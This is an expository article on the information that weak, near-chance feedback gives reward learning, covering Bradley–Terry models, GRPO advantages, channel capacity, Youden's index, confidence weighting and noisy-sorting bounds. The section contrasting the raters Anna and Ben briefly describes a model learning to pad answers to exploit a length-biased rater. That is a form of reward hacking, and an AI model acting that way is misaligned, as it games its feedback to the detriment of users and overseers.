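# How much reward information near-chance feedback can deliver

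## Learning a reward from feedback barely better than a coin toss

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their feedback, then train a system to provide it. Some of that feedback is very poor. For example, a rater who compares two chatbot answers to the same question might pick the better one only 55 times in 100, when a coin toss would pick it about 50 times. Each of her choices then holds less than a hundredth of a bit (a unit defined below) of information about which answer is better. Researchers disagree about how far a developer can get by collecting more of these choices.

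A near-chance channel is a source of feedback whose labels agree with the truth only slightly more often than guesses would. A label is a single piece of feedback, such as "the left answer is better". Hurried raters can be such a channel, and so can a program that checks answers badly. Implicit cues may be another example. These are signals people give without meaning to rate anything, such as glances, mouse movements or brain responses.

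### How feedback becomes a reward

A reward is a number that measures how good an output is. Developers want one for every output a model might produce, because training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Nobody can write a formula for how good an answer to an arbitrary question is, so developers estimate the reward instead. For language models, people usually judge a sample of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model can then score outputs that no person has looked at.

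The judgments come in several forms. In a comparison, the rater picks the better of two answers. In a rating, she scores one answer on a scale, often from 1 to 5, so her ratings also show how far apart two answers are. In Lambert's example, two answers are rated 5 and 2, and training can use the gap of 3 as a margin, which trains the reward model to score them further apart than a pair rated 4 and 3. A check sorts outputs into correct and incorrect, such as by matching a final answer against a key or running a program on test cases. A reward model can also learn to predict the results of these checks, either for a whole answer or for each step of the reasoning.

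Comparisons arrive without numbers, so the learner needs an assumption that ties choices to rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal the difference in their rewards, r(A) − r(B), or in terms of probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 0.2, its chance is 55%. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

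Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. Suppose A is the better answer, the two scores start out equal, and a hundred raters as weak as the one above judge the pair, making independent errors. About 55 labels push A's score up relative to B's and about 45 push it down. Every push is the same size at first, so the net effect is that of ten correct labels. The gap between the scores then grows until the model predicts a 55% chance that a rater prefers A, where the pushes balance. The gap at that point is about 0.2.

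However, a difference of 0.2 is ambiguous. The answers may be almost equally good, or A may be much better in some way that raters rarely notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small gap in reward. It also uses one number to represent several qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, as RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* points out.

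### How the reward trains the model

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a score as its reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from a reward model or directly from an automatic check. Using an automatic check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round of a common version of this training, group relative policy optimization:

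1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a raw score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The model's parameters move so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

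If a checker gives four answers the scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the two answers that scored 1 is actually wrong, the update strengthens it exactly as much as the right one, and nothing in the round shows which is which. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

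### Accuracy, edge and flip rate

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the truth. Random guessing gets 50% of binary labels right on average, so the more useful figure is the edge, ε, which is accuracy minus one half. The rater with 55% accuracy has an edge of 0.05. Her flip rate, the probability that her label is the reverse of the truth, is 0.45. When errors are symmetric, meaning equally likely whichever label is correct, the flip rate is one half minus the edge.

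Communication engineers call this a binary symmetric channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces it with a faulty disk drive that flips each stored 0 or 1 with probability f and otherwise returns it correctly. Here, the stored digit represents which answer is better, the returned digit is the rater's choice, and f is 0.45.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

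How much does such a channel deliver? The tools for answering come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, of probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. If one side comes up nine times in ten, the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits, because an observer can already guess the outcome fairly well. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

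Mutual information is the average amount by which observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the truth and Y is the label, then

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the truth that remains after seeing the label. Shannon's own example shows why counting correct labels does not do the same job. A source sends 1,000 random binary digits a second, and noise reverses one in a hundred. It is tempting to credit the channel with 990 bits a second. But the receiver doesn't know which ten digits are wrong, and that ignorance costs about 81 bits, so the true figure is 919. With a flip rate of one half, the tempting method would still credit the channel with 500 bits a second. The true figure is zero, and the receiver could throw the channel away and toss a coin with equal success.

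How much information a rater's labels carry depends partly on what she has to judge. If the better answer always appeared on the left, her labels would add no information about which answer is better. A channel's capacity doesn't depend on what is sent, because it is the most information the channel can carry per use over all ways of choosing what to send. For the binary symmetric channel, capacity is 1 − H(f), which the channel reaches when the two possible truths are equally likely. A developer can easily meet that condition in comparisons by putting the two answers in random order.

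Shannon also proved that a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with errors as rare as desired, by suitably encoding the message in long blocks. A rater gives one verdict at a time on whatever pair she sees, without any such encoding, so capacity is an upper limit on the information per verdict, and a developer may well get less.

### Youden's index

Checkers often make one kind of mistake more than the other. A strict checker, for example, may reject many correct answers and pass few wrong ones. Youden's index, J, accounts for both kinds of mistake. It is the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that the checker passes) minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it passes). A checker that passes 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones has a J of 0.10. A checker with symmetric errors and 55% accuracy passes 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong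 ones, so its J is also 0.10. When errors are symmetric, J is twice the edge over chance.

If nine answers in ten are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is zero because its verdicts carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) explains that when errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, J is the gap between the average score of a correct answer and that of a wrong one. In training, subtracting the group average removes whatever the two kinds of answer have in common and leaves this gap as the signal.

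J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a useless one, and negative for one that is more likely to pass a wrong answer than a right one. A rater who is right only 45 times in 100 provides as much information as one who is right 55 times, because anyone who knows she is wrong more often than right can reverse her verdicts. But an algorithm that takes her verdicts at face value will reinforce the wrong answers.

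All of these measures assume a standard of correctness, which the designer has to choose. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning. Accepting it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants correct answers.

### Two raters with the same accuracy

Accuracy leaves out something that matters at least as much. Consider two raters who are both right 55 times in 100.

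Anna pays attention to one pair in ten, regardless of what the answers contain, and judges it correctly. She picks at random on the other nine. Out of 100 pairs, she gets 10 right by reading and about 45 by luck. Ben always prefers the longer answer, which happens to be better in 55 out of 100 pairs in this batch.

Anna's errors are random and Ben's are systematic, in the sense that *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines for automatic checkers. Random error is independent of the question and the output once the truth is fixed, while systematic error is a function of them, as when a verdict depends on a keyword. If Anna's attention lapsed mainly on long or technical answers, her errors would be systematic too, even though each of her guesses was a fair coin toss.

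To someone who knows nothing else about the pair, a single label from Anna carries as many bits as one from Ben, but adding more labelers helps only if they are like Anna. If a thousand labelers like her judged one pair, about 550 would vote for the better answer, and the majority would very probably be right. A thousand labelers like Ben would all vote for the longer answer, which is the worse one in 45 pairs out of 100. A second labeler like Ben therefore adds no information to the first, and even the first adds none for a learner that knows his rule and can measure length itself.

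Training widens the gap because the model's outputs change as it learns. Anna's flip rate stays at 0.45 whatever the model writes, but Ben's 55% accuracy applied to one batch of answers. A model trained on his labels can earn more reward by padding, and once it pads its bad answers, length no longer goes with quality and his accuracy falls. Egashira and colleagues include this difference in the distinction between random and systematic error. Error rates stay constant under random noise, but they can shift under systematic error because the model may learn to trigger the errors or to avoid them. Avoiding them can be harmless, as when a checker rejects correct answers in an unusual format and the model switches format. Gupta and Joshi call systematic false positives "exploitable" only when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

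### Three views of weak feedback

The first view is that enough labels overcome any random error, so a small edge over chance slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". Xing develops the second view, that weak labels are often weak because they miss what matters, and more labels of the same kind will miss it too. The third view is that a learner that already knows most of what it needs can manage with very few bits of feedback, because the feedback only has to select among its existing abilities.

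These views could both be right, each about a different channel, but they disagree about what a typical weak channel is like. The first view assumes that errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake doesn't make the next rater's more likely. That assumption fails when raters share Ben's taste for length or are fooled by the same fluent but false paragraph. The effect of a shared bias also depends a good deal on whether the learner can exploit it. A fixed ranking of old answers is affected only by the mistakes already in the labels, whereas a model that writes new answers can find ones that lead raters to make more mistakes.

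The remaining disagreement is over how much the learner already knows, which can also be measured in bits. Picking one of eight equally likely candidate behaviours takes 3 bits, and picking one of a million takes about 20. A capable language model may be nearer the first case than the second. Prior knowledge reduces the feedback a model needs, but it also limits what the model can learn from that feedback. Rad and colleagues point out that RLVR can only strengthen answers the model sometimes produces, so if it never solves a problem, even a perfect checker has no correct attempt to reward.

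## How many bits one weak label carries

The rater with 55% accuracy provides about 0.0072 bits with each choice. The derivation is easier with mutual information written the other way round, as the uncertainty about the label Y minus the uncertainty that remains once the truth X is fixed:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

With the two answers in random order, the label's entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who already knew the better answer would still be unsure whether the rater had made a mistake on this pair. That uncertainty is H(f), where f is the rater's flip rate, so one label carries 1 − H(f) bits of information about which answer is better. With f = 0.45, H(f) is 0.9928, so the label carries 0.0072 bits and more than 99% of its entropy is noise. Xing draws the same distinction between a label's entropy and its information about reward.

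### Information falls with the square of the edge

Close to chance, a simpler formula is accurate enough. H(p) is highest at p = ½, where its slope is zero and its second derivative is −4/ln 2. A small step of ε away from ½ therefore lowers it by half of 4/ln 2, times ε²:

1 − H(½ − ε) ≈ (2/ln 2) ε² ≈ 2.9 ε²

*Sampling with Walsh Transforms* (2015) gives the same result as d²/(2 ln 2), where d is twice the edge.

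The information scales with the square of the rater's edge over chance because right and wrong labels nearly cancel. Suppose the 55% rater labels 100 different pairs. Each correct label raises the probability assigned to the true answer from 0.50 to 0.55, a gain of log₂(0.55/0.50), or 0.138 bits. Each wrong label lowers it to 0.45, a loss of 0.152 bits. The 55 gains total 7.56 bits and the 45 losses total 6.84, leaving 0.72 bits for the batch. Halving the edge roughly halves both the gain or loss from each label and the surplus of correct labels over wrong ones, so the information falls to about a quarter.

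| Accuracy | Edge (ε) | Bits per label | Approximation, 2.9ε² | Labels per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.00029 | 0.00029 | about 3,470 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2 |

One label from a 55% rater carries as much information as 25 labels from a 51% rater, so the extra four points of accuracy can justify paying much more per label. The last column applies to labels spread over different pairs. Judging a single pair reliably takes more than 138 labels at 55% accuracy, because labels on the same pair carry overlapping information.

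### Unequal errors and rare successes

An automatic checker may pass wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones, and right answers may be rare. Both change the calculation. Let π be the share of outputs that are correct and q the share that the checker passes. With TPR and FPR as the true-positive and false-positive rates, one verdict carries exactly

I = H(q) − π H(TPR) − (1 − π) H(FPR)

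When Youden's index J is small, both rates are close to q. The true-positive rate is q + (1 − π)J and the false-positive rate is q − πJ. Expanding H around q, the terms in J cancel and the terms in J² leave

I ≈ J² π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2 · q(1 − q))

This reduces to the formula for symmetric errors when π and q are both one half and J equals 2ε. *New Results on the DMC Capacity and Renyi's Divergence* (2017) analyzes a channel that is slightly reliable for one input and a coin toss for the other. Its capacity comes to d²/(8 ln 2), where d is twice the edge on the reliable input. J is d/2 here, so the two formulas agree. The earlier checker, which passes 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, is an example of such a channel. If half the answers are correct, each verdict carries about 0.0072 bits, as much as a label from the 55% rater.

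Because of the factor π(1 − π), a verdict carries less information on hard tasks. If a checker has a J of 0.10 and passes about half of everything, its verdict carries 0.0072 bits when the model solves the task half the time. This falls to 0.0026 bits when the model solves the task one time in ten, and to 0.00029 bits, about 25 times less than on the even task, when it solves it one time in a hundred. At that point, although the checker's J hasn't changed, its verdict carries only as much information as a label from a 51% rater on the even task.

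Part of the drop is unavoidable. When only 1% of answers are correct, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, about 12 times less than on the even task. The information falls further, by a factor of 25, because most of the passes come from the many wrong answers, so the verdicts also resolve a smaller share of the uncertainty. In RLVR, where each attempt typically ends in one verdict, this favours problems that the model solves about half the time. Comparisons avoid the penalty because random ordering keeps π at one half.

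Two checkers with the same J, and even the same accuracy, can give quite different amounts of information. The denominator, q(1 − q), is smaller for a strict checker, so its verdicts carry more. Suppose a checker passes 11% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. Its J is still 0.10, and its accuracy on an even task is still 55%, but its passes are right 11 times in 12. Each verdict carries 0.037 bits on average, five times as much as a verdict from a checker with symmetric errors. (The approximation gives 0.032, because J is no longer small next to q.) On the task with 1% correct answers, the strict checker yields about 0.0024 bits per verdict, roughly eight times as much as the lenient one.

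### What confidence adds

The difference can be even larger when a source indicates how sure it is. Anna, the rater who reads one pair in ten and guesses on the other nine, is 55% accurate, which corresponds to 0.0072 bits per label in the table. That figure is right only if nobody can tell which pairs she read. If she marks those pairs, each marked label is certain and carries a full bit, and each unmarked label carries nothing. Her labels then average 0.1 bits, about 14 times as much, even though her choices are the same.

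Raising a label's reliability from 50% to 55% adds 0.007 bits, whereas raising it from 95% to 100% adds 0.29 bits. Both changes raise accuracy by five percentage points, so accuracy doesn't capture the difference. At the same average accuracy, a source with a few highly reliable labels therefore delivers more information than one whose labels are all equally reliable.

Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2021) generalize this in *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification*. Suppose the two possible truths are equally likely, and a source reports a confidence c with each label, where labels with confidence c are right that share of the time. The source's information per label is then the average of 1 − H(c) over its labels. For a given accuracy, they prove that this information is lowest when confidence never varies and highest when the source is always either certain or guessing.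 In terms of the edge ε, the minimum is about 2.9ε² near chance and the maximum is exactly 2ε. The ratio between them grows as accuracy approaches chance, so confidence can make the largest proportional difference for the least accurate sources. At 70% accuracy the limits are 0.12 and 0.4 bits, a little over threefold apart, while at 51% they are 0.00029 and 0.02 bits, a factor of about 69.

Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, calculate that a 70% accurate source with normally distributed noise carries 0.18 bits, which is nearer the lower limit. They expect this of judgments such as which side of a screen has more dots, because certainty there comes in degrees. General-knowledge questions are closer to the upper limit, since people tend either to know the answer or to guess. A rater who skips most of her reading probably resembles someone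 answering general-knowledge questions. If she reads everything but forms only a faint impression, reporting her confidence adds little information.

The marks help even when they are imperfect. If Anna is right on only 90% of the pairs she marks and guesses on the rest, her overall accuracy is 54%. Her labels then carry an average of 0.053 bits each with the marks, still more than eleven times the 0.0046 bits they carry without them.

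A learner can use confidence by weighting each label by its log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is the probability that the label is correct. Meyen and colleagues use this weighting as the best way to combine independent sources. A guess gets a weight of 0, a 55% label 0.2 and a 90% label 2.2. In their example, three independent sources that are each 70% accurate reach 78% together if their confidence is constant, and 89% if each source is certain on some labels and guesses on the rest.

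The weight grows without limit as c approaches 1, so one rater who is certain and wrong can outvote any number of cautious ones. A developer can protect against this by checking a sample of labels against known answers. Meyen and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, replace each stated confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were correct. A rater who is right only 65% of the time when she says "90% sure" then does no harm, as long as she uses the scale consistently.

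A developer who saves only a rater's choice, or reduces a confidence scale to sure and unsure, may discard most of the information a weak source provided. In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) proposes a measure of confidence that rises with the number of levels people assess correctly, so a finer scale is useful if raters can use it. The same applies to language models used as raters, though their confidence needs to be tested separately. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compares four older open models on trivia questions and finds a twofold difference in how informative their confidence is about whether they are right. The models' accuracy does not predict how they rank on this measure.

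Finer labels can help even without a confidence score. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained networks to detect eye disease in photographs that doctors had graded on a five-point scale. One network learned all five grades, and another learned only whether the disease had passed a threshold. When both were tested on whether the disease had passed that threshold, the first misclassified 9.9% of the test images and the second 11.3%.

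Developers can also ask raters for more than a binary label, which carries at most 1 bit however good the rater. In the word-sentiment task of *Beyond Labels* (2026), the rater selects one word from a list of four and then labels it, which raises the maximum to 3 bits. Each response took longer, about 6.5 seconds instead of 4.4, but the learner reached 75% accuracy after 468 responses instead of 1,310, which roughly halved the rater's total time.

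### What noisy labels are worth to a neural network

These figures are for an ideal learner, and a neural network might extract much less. Guan and colleagues also ran an early check on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave each training label an 80% chance of being changed to one of the other nine digits, so the labels were right 20% of the time, compared with 10% for random guesses.

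A perfect label for ten equally common digits carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A label that is right 20% of the time carries 0.064 bits, about 1.9% as much. At that ratio, 60,000 noisy labels should be worth 1,148 clean ones. In practice, a network needed about 1,000 clean labels to reach a similar test error, so the noisy labels were worth most of what was predicted.

Counting the correct labels, about 12,000 of the 60,000, would have given far too high an estimate of the set's value. Statistically, the labels look like those of someone who knows one digit in nine and guesses among all ten for the rest. If this person had marked the digits she knew, the set would have contained 6,667 clean labels, nearly six times the value predicted without marks.

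The check is encouraging, but it covers only one noise rate and purely random errors. The noisy set also had about 60 times as many images as the clean one, and the extra images may themselves have helped the network. In a related experiment, their network misclassified 1.0% of test images when trained on correct labels, 2.3% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.2% when 80% were wrong. With enough examples, a network can become much more accurate than the labels it learned from.

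With more than two classes, the error rate alone says little about how close labels are to chance. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, calculate the share of label information lost when errors at rate p fall evenly on the wrong classes among n:

share lost = [H(p) + p log₂(n − 1)] / log₂ n

If half the labels are wrong, a label loses all its information with two classes, 78% with ten and 60% with a thousand. With n classes, all the information is lost only when the error rate p reaches (n − 1)/n, the error rate of random guesses.

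Peng and Jin's experiments are consistent with this, although they do not isolate the effect of the number of classes. When half the labels were wrong, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% on the ten-class data set CIFAR-10, but did not fall on the full thousand-class ImageNet, which is much larger. They trained the networks longer as they added noise, so that each saw the same number of correct labels. The results therefore show how much harm the wrong labels did, not how much a network would learn from a fixed number of noisy labels. Peng and Jin also treat only the correct labels as informative, which overstates the value of those labels for the same reason that counting correct digits on MNIST does.

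### Bits in the labels and bits in the model

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tested a simple network on MNIST at a range of noise rates. The second column below gives the share of a perfect label's information that the noisy label keeps, and the other columns give average results over ten runs.

| Wrong labels | Information kept | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 passes |
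|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 33% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 13.5% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 20.0% |
| 100% | 4.6% | not reported | 0.5% |

Labels that are always wrong carry more than twice as much information as labels that are right 20% of the time. An always-wrong label rules out one digit, which provides 0.15 bits of information. After training on always-wrong labels, the network named the right digit on only 0.5% of test images, far below chance, yet its predictions carried 4.0% of the full information about the digit. Ranking by accuracy would favor the networks trained on random labels, which were right 10.1% of the time, even though their predictions carried only 0.2% of the information.

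The last two columns show that a network can also lose what it has learned. With 80% of labels wrong, accuracy peaked after about three passes through the data and then fell to 20% as the network memorized the individual errors. The labels contained the same information throughout, so the number of bits that end up in the final model depends on when the developer stops training as well as on how many the data set contains.

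Knowing the error rates does not recover the lost information. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) prove that label noise reduces the information each example carries about the true labelling before any correction is applied. When they gave a standard correction method the exact probability of every kind of mistake, its accuracy on CIFAR images still peaked early, then fell with longer training to the level of an uncorrected network.

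Feng and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the missing information. The early peak suggests that something else contributed, since the labels were evidently good enough to train a better model than the final one. Changing the learner also made a large difference. On CIFAR-10 with a 90% noise rate, the standard correction reached 43% accuracy. A version that blended training images and trained only a final layer, on top of a network pretrained without labels, reached 82.5%. But on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, the same version scored 62%, compared with 70% for the standard correction.

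Increasing the number of labels per image helped more steadily. As the number rose from one to ten, noise correction approached the accuracy of an ideal learner trained with the correct labels identified.

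## The first view: enough labels overcome any random error

If errors are purely random, a developer can reach any reliability short of certainty by collecting more labels. Theorists have worked out quite precisely how many labels this takes, for single questions as well as for whole rankings and reward functions.

### The cost of settling one question

Suppose raters who are right 55% of the time judge one pair of answers and the majority decides. Out of 100 labels, on average 55 will be right, which is 5 more than half. Luck typically moves that count by about 5 in either direction, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Out of 400 labels, on average 220 will be right, which is 20 more than half, but luck typically moves the count by only about 10, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

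In general, n labels give an expected margin of εn and a standard deviation of about √n/2. The majority is 95% reliable when the margin equals 1.645 standard deviations, so

n ≈ (1.645 / 2ε)² ≈ 0.68 / ε²

That comes to about 270 labels at 55% accuracy and 6,800 at 51%. Halving the margin above 50% quadruples the number of labels needed. Increasing reliability takes far fewer extra labels than making up for lower accuracy. At 55% accuracy, about 540 labels give 99% reliability and 950 give 99.9%.

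A developer who looks at the labels as they arrive can often stop sooner. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyze a rule that updates the probability that A is better after every label and stops once either answer is likely enough. If all raters are equally accurate, this amounts to stopping when one answer leads by a set number of votes. For 95% reliability with 55% raters the lead is 15 votes, which takes 136 labels on average. (That is just under the 138 labels that carry one bit, because an answer with 95% reliability still leaves more than a quarter of a bit of doubt.)

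| Accuracy | Majority of a fixed number | Stopping at a set lead (average) | Minimum average for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65 | 37 | 33 |
| 55% | 270 | 136 | 132 |
| 51% | 6,800 | 3,340 | 3,310 |

### Why no method avoids the square

The last column of the table comes from a short argument that applies to every possible way of using the labels:

1. A method with 95% reliability must choose A at least 95% of the time when A is better, and at most 5% of the time when B is better. Only the labels can make it behave differently in the two cases.
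2. A correct label multiplies the odds on the true answer by (½ + ε)/(½ − ε), and a wrong label divides them by the same number. Near chance, each label therefore moves the log-odds by about 4ε, up or down.
3. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by a share of 2ε. The average movement towards the truth is therefore 2ε × 4ε, or 8ε², per label. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For independent labels it adds up, so n labels supply 8ε²n.
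4. Processing the labels cannot increase that total. The method's verdict is itself like a single label with 95% accuracy, which moves the log-odds by (0.95 − 0.05) × ln 19, or 2.65, on average.
5. The labels must supply at least as much as the verdict, so n is at least 2.65/(8ε²), or about 0.33/ε².

The edge is squared here, as it was in the information per label. A better method can change the constant factor but not the exponent.

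Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't remove the square either. *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) explains why in a proof about search. Whatever the earlier answers were, the next one is a toss of one of two coins, with heads probability ½ + a or ½ − a. The information it carries is therefore at most the divergence between those coins, which is on the order of a², so finding the right one of M possibilities takes on the order of log M / a² answers.

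### Noisy binary search

Well-chosen questions can still save many labels. If a developer has ranked 1,023 answers from worst to best, a new answer could go in any of 1,024 positions. With a perfect rater, she can find the right position in 10 comparisons, each time comparing the new answer with the middle one of those remaining and discarding half of the positions.

With raters who are right 55% of the time, she could settle each of those comparisons before moving on to the next. To get all ten right with 95% probability, she needs each to be about 99.5% reliable. If she stops collecting labels once one option leads by a set number, that takes about 268 labels per comparison, or 2,680 in total.

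Many of those labels add relatively little information because they go to questions that are already nearly settled. Once the learner is 90% sure which of two answers is better, another label provides only about a third as much information as the first. The learner would do better to ask a question it is less sure about, and return to the settled one if later answers cast doubt on earlier ones.

Noisy binary search does this, using an idea from Horstein's work on sending a number over a noisy channel when the sender can see what the receiver got. According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), the sender always transmits whether the number lies above or below the median of the receiver's current belief. Later work showed that this choice leaves the least uncertainty. Burnashev and Zigangirov published a version with proven guarantees in 1974.

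For example, suppose there are seven ranked answers, so the new one has eight possible positions, each with probability 0.125.

1. The rater compares the new answer with the fourth, which splits the belief in half. She prefers the new one.
2. The learner multiplies the probability of each of the four upper positions by 1 + 2ε, or 1.1, and of each lower one by 0.9. The upper half now has a total probability of 0.55.
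3. The fourth answer is still the nearest to the median, so the learner asks about it again. If the new answer wins again, the upper half rises to about 0.60.
4. The median is now closer to the fifth answer, so the next comparison is with that one.

If both of those labels were wrong, the new answer will tend to lose later comparisons, and the learner's belief in it will drift back down. Burnashev and Zigangirov's own version is more cautious. According to *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019), it updates as if the labels were less accurate than they are, to limit the damage from wrong ones.

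For n positions, flip rate p and an allowed failure probability δ, Gu and Xu give the average cost of Burnashev and Zigangirov's method as at most

[log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)] / (1 − H(p))

With 1,024 positions, raters who are right 55% of the time and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about 2,020 labels, a quarter fewer than settling each comparison in turn would take. Most of those labels go toward the 10 bits needed to identify a position, at 138 labels per bit.

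The saving tends to grow with the size of the search. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, tested a related algorithm with an edge of 0.1 and a billion positions, and found that plain repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples. Two earlier algorithms did worse than repetition in practice, despite having better theoretical growth rates. Gretta and Price estimated that the better of the two would overtake repetition only with more than 10 to the power of 10¹¹ positions, so a developer can't choose a method by growth rate alone.

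### The exact price of a ranking

To rank n items from scratch, a learner with a perfect rater needs about n log₂ n comparisons when n is large. Gu and Xu prove that with independent errors at flip rate p, the number becomes

[1/(1 − H(p)) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))] × n log₂ n

This is both necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that approaches 1 as n grows, for the chance of any ranking mistake to approach 0.

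The first term arises because a ranking of n items contains about n log₂ n bits and each comparison provides at most 1 − H(p) bits. The second term is the number of comparisons needed to make sure that neighbours in the final ranking are in the right order. There are n − 1 neighbouring pairs, and a mistake in any one makes the ranking wrong, so each pair needs an error probability of around 1/n.

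At 55% accuracy the terms are 138.4 and 34.5, so the ranking takes about 173 times as many comparisons as with a perfect rater. For 100 items, n log₂ n is 664 and the noisy total is roughly 115,000. At 51% accuracy the multiplier is about 4,330 and the total is nearly 2.9 million. These totals are only a guide, since the theorem concerns very large n. For instance, specifying an order of 100 items takes 525 bits rather than 664. By the capacity argument in *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022), getting 525 bits at 55% accuracy takes at least about 73,000 comparisons.

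Repeating each comparison takes considerably more labels. To have a 95% chance of getting all 664 comparisons right, a learner that settles each one separately has to wait for a 48-vote lead on each, or about 319,000 labels in total. A fixed number of repeats fails completely as the list grows, because more comparisons mean more chances for a majority to be wrong. Wang and colleagues show this for merge sort, a standard sorting method.

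Gu and Xu's algorithm saves labels by allowing some errors at first and correcting them later. It ranks a small random sample of the items, then uses noisy binary search to place every other item between two members of the sample, which puts some items in the wrong place. It makes enough comparisons for a nearly certain order only within the resulting short lists, then corrects the few misplacements.

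### Rewards with many parameters

A ranking covers only the items in it, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. It must also estimate how much rewards differ, not just their order.

In the simplest Bradley–Terry setting, every answer has its own unknown reward. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) shows that the accuracy of an estimated difference between two rewards depends on how the whole set of comparisons connects the answers. The paper treats each comparison as a wire with a resistance of 1 in an electrical network, and the main part of the error for a pair of answers grows with the square root of the network's resistance between them. One hundred direct comparisons give a resistance of 0.01. If raters also compare each of the two answers 100 times with a third, the indirect route lowers the resistance to 0.0067, the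 same as 50 more direct comparisons would.

The choice of pairs can therefore matter as much as the number of labels. Comparing every pair among 100 answers once takes 4,950 comparisons and gives every pair a resistance of 0.02, equivalent to 50 direct comparisons. Arranging the same 4,950 comparisons in a chain, with 50 between each answer and the next, gives neighbours the same resistance. But the two ends of the chain have a resistance of 1.98, so the main error term for that pair is about ten times larger. Han and colleagues prove that comparing a random selection of pairs is still enough for consistent estimates if each pair's chance of selection is somewhat above (log n)/n.

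Models that must score new answers usually describe each answer by a list of d features, and the simplest assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner then has d weights to estimate. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, study this model when someone deliberately flips labels at random to protect the raters' privacy. A Bradley–Terry choice survives with probability ½ + ε and the flip reverses it otherwise. For rewards and features of limited size, their upper bound on the squared error grows as

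(d / n) × 1/(2ε)²

and they prove a lower bound that grows in the same way near chance. Twice as many features take twice as many labels. If choices survive 55% of the time, the upper bound calls for 100 times as many labels as without the flips, and if they survive 51% of the time, 2,500 times as many.

Chowdhury and colleagues' estimator uses the known flip rate to correct the loss it minimizes. Without this correction, the estimated rewards are too close together. When two options differ in reward by 1, the higher-reward option is chosen 73% of the time, but randomly flipping labels at a rate of 45% lowers this to 52.3%. An uncorrected estimator would then put the difference at about 0.09. In simulations with five features and 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, the corrected estimates kept improving with more data even when only 52.5% of choices were left unflipped.

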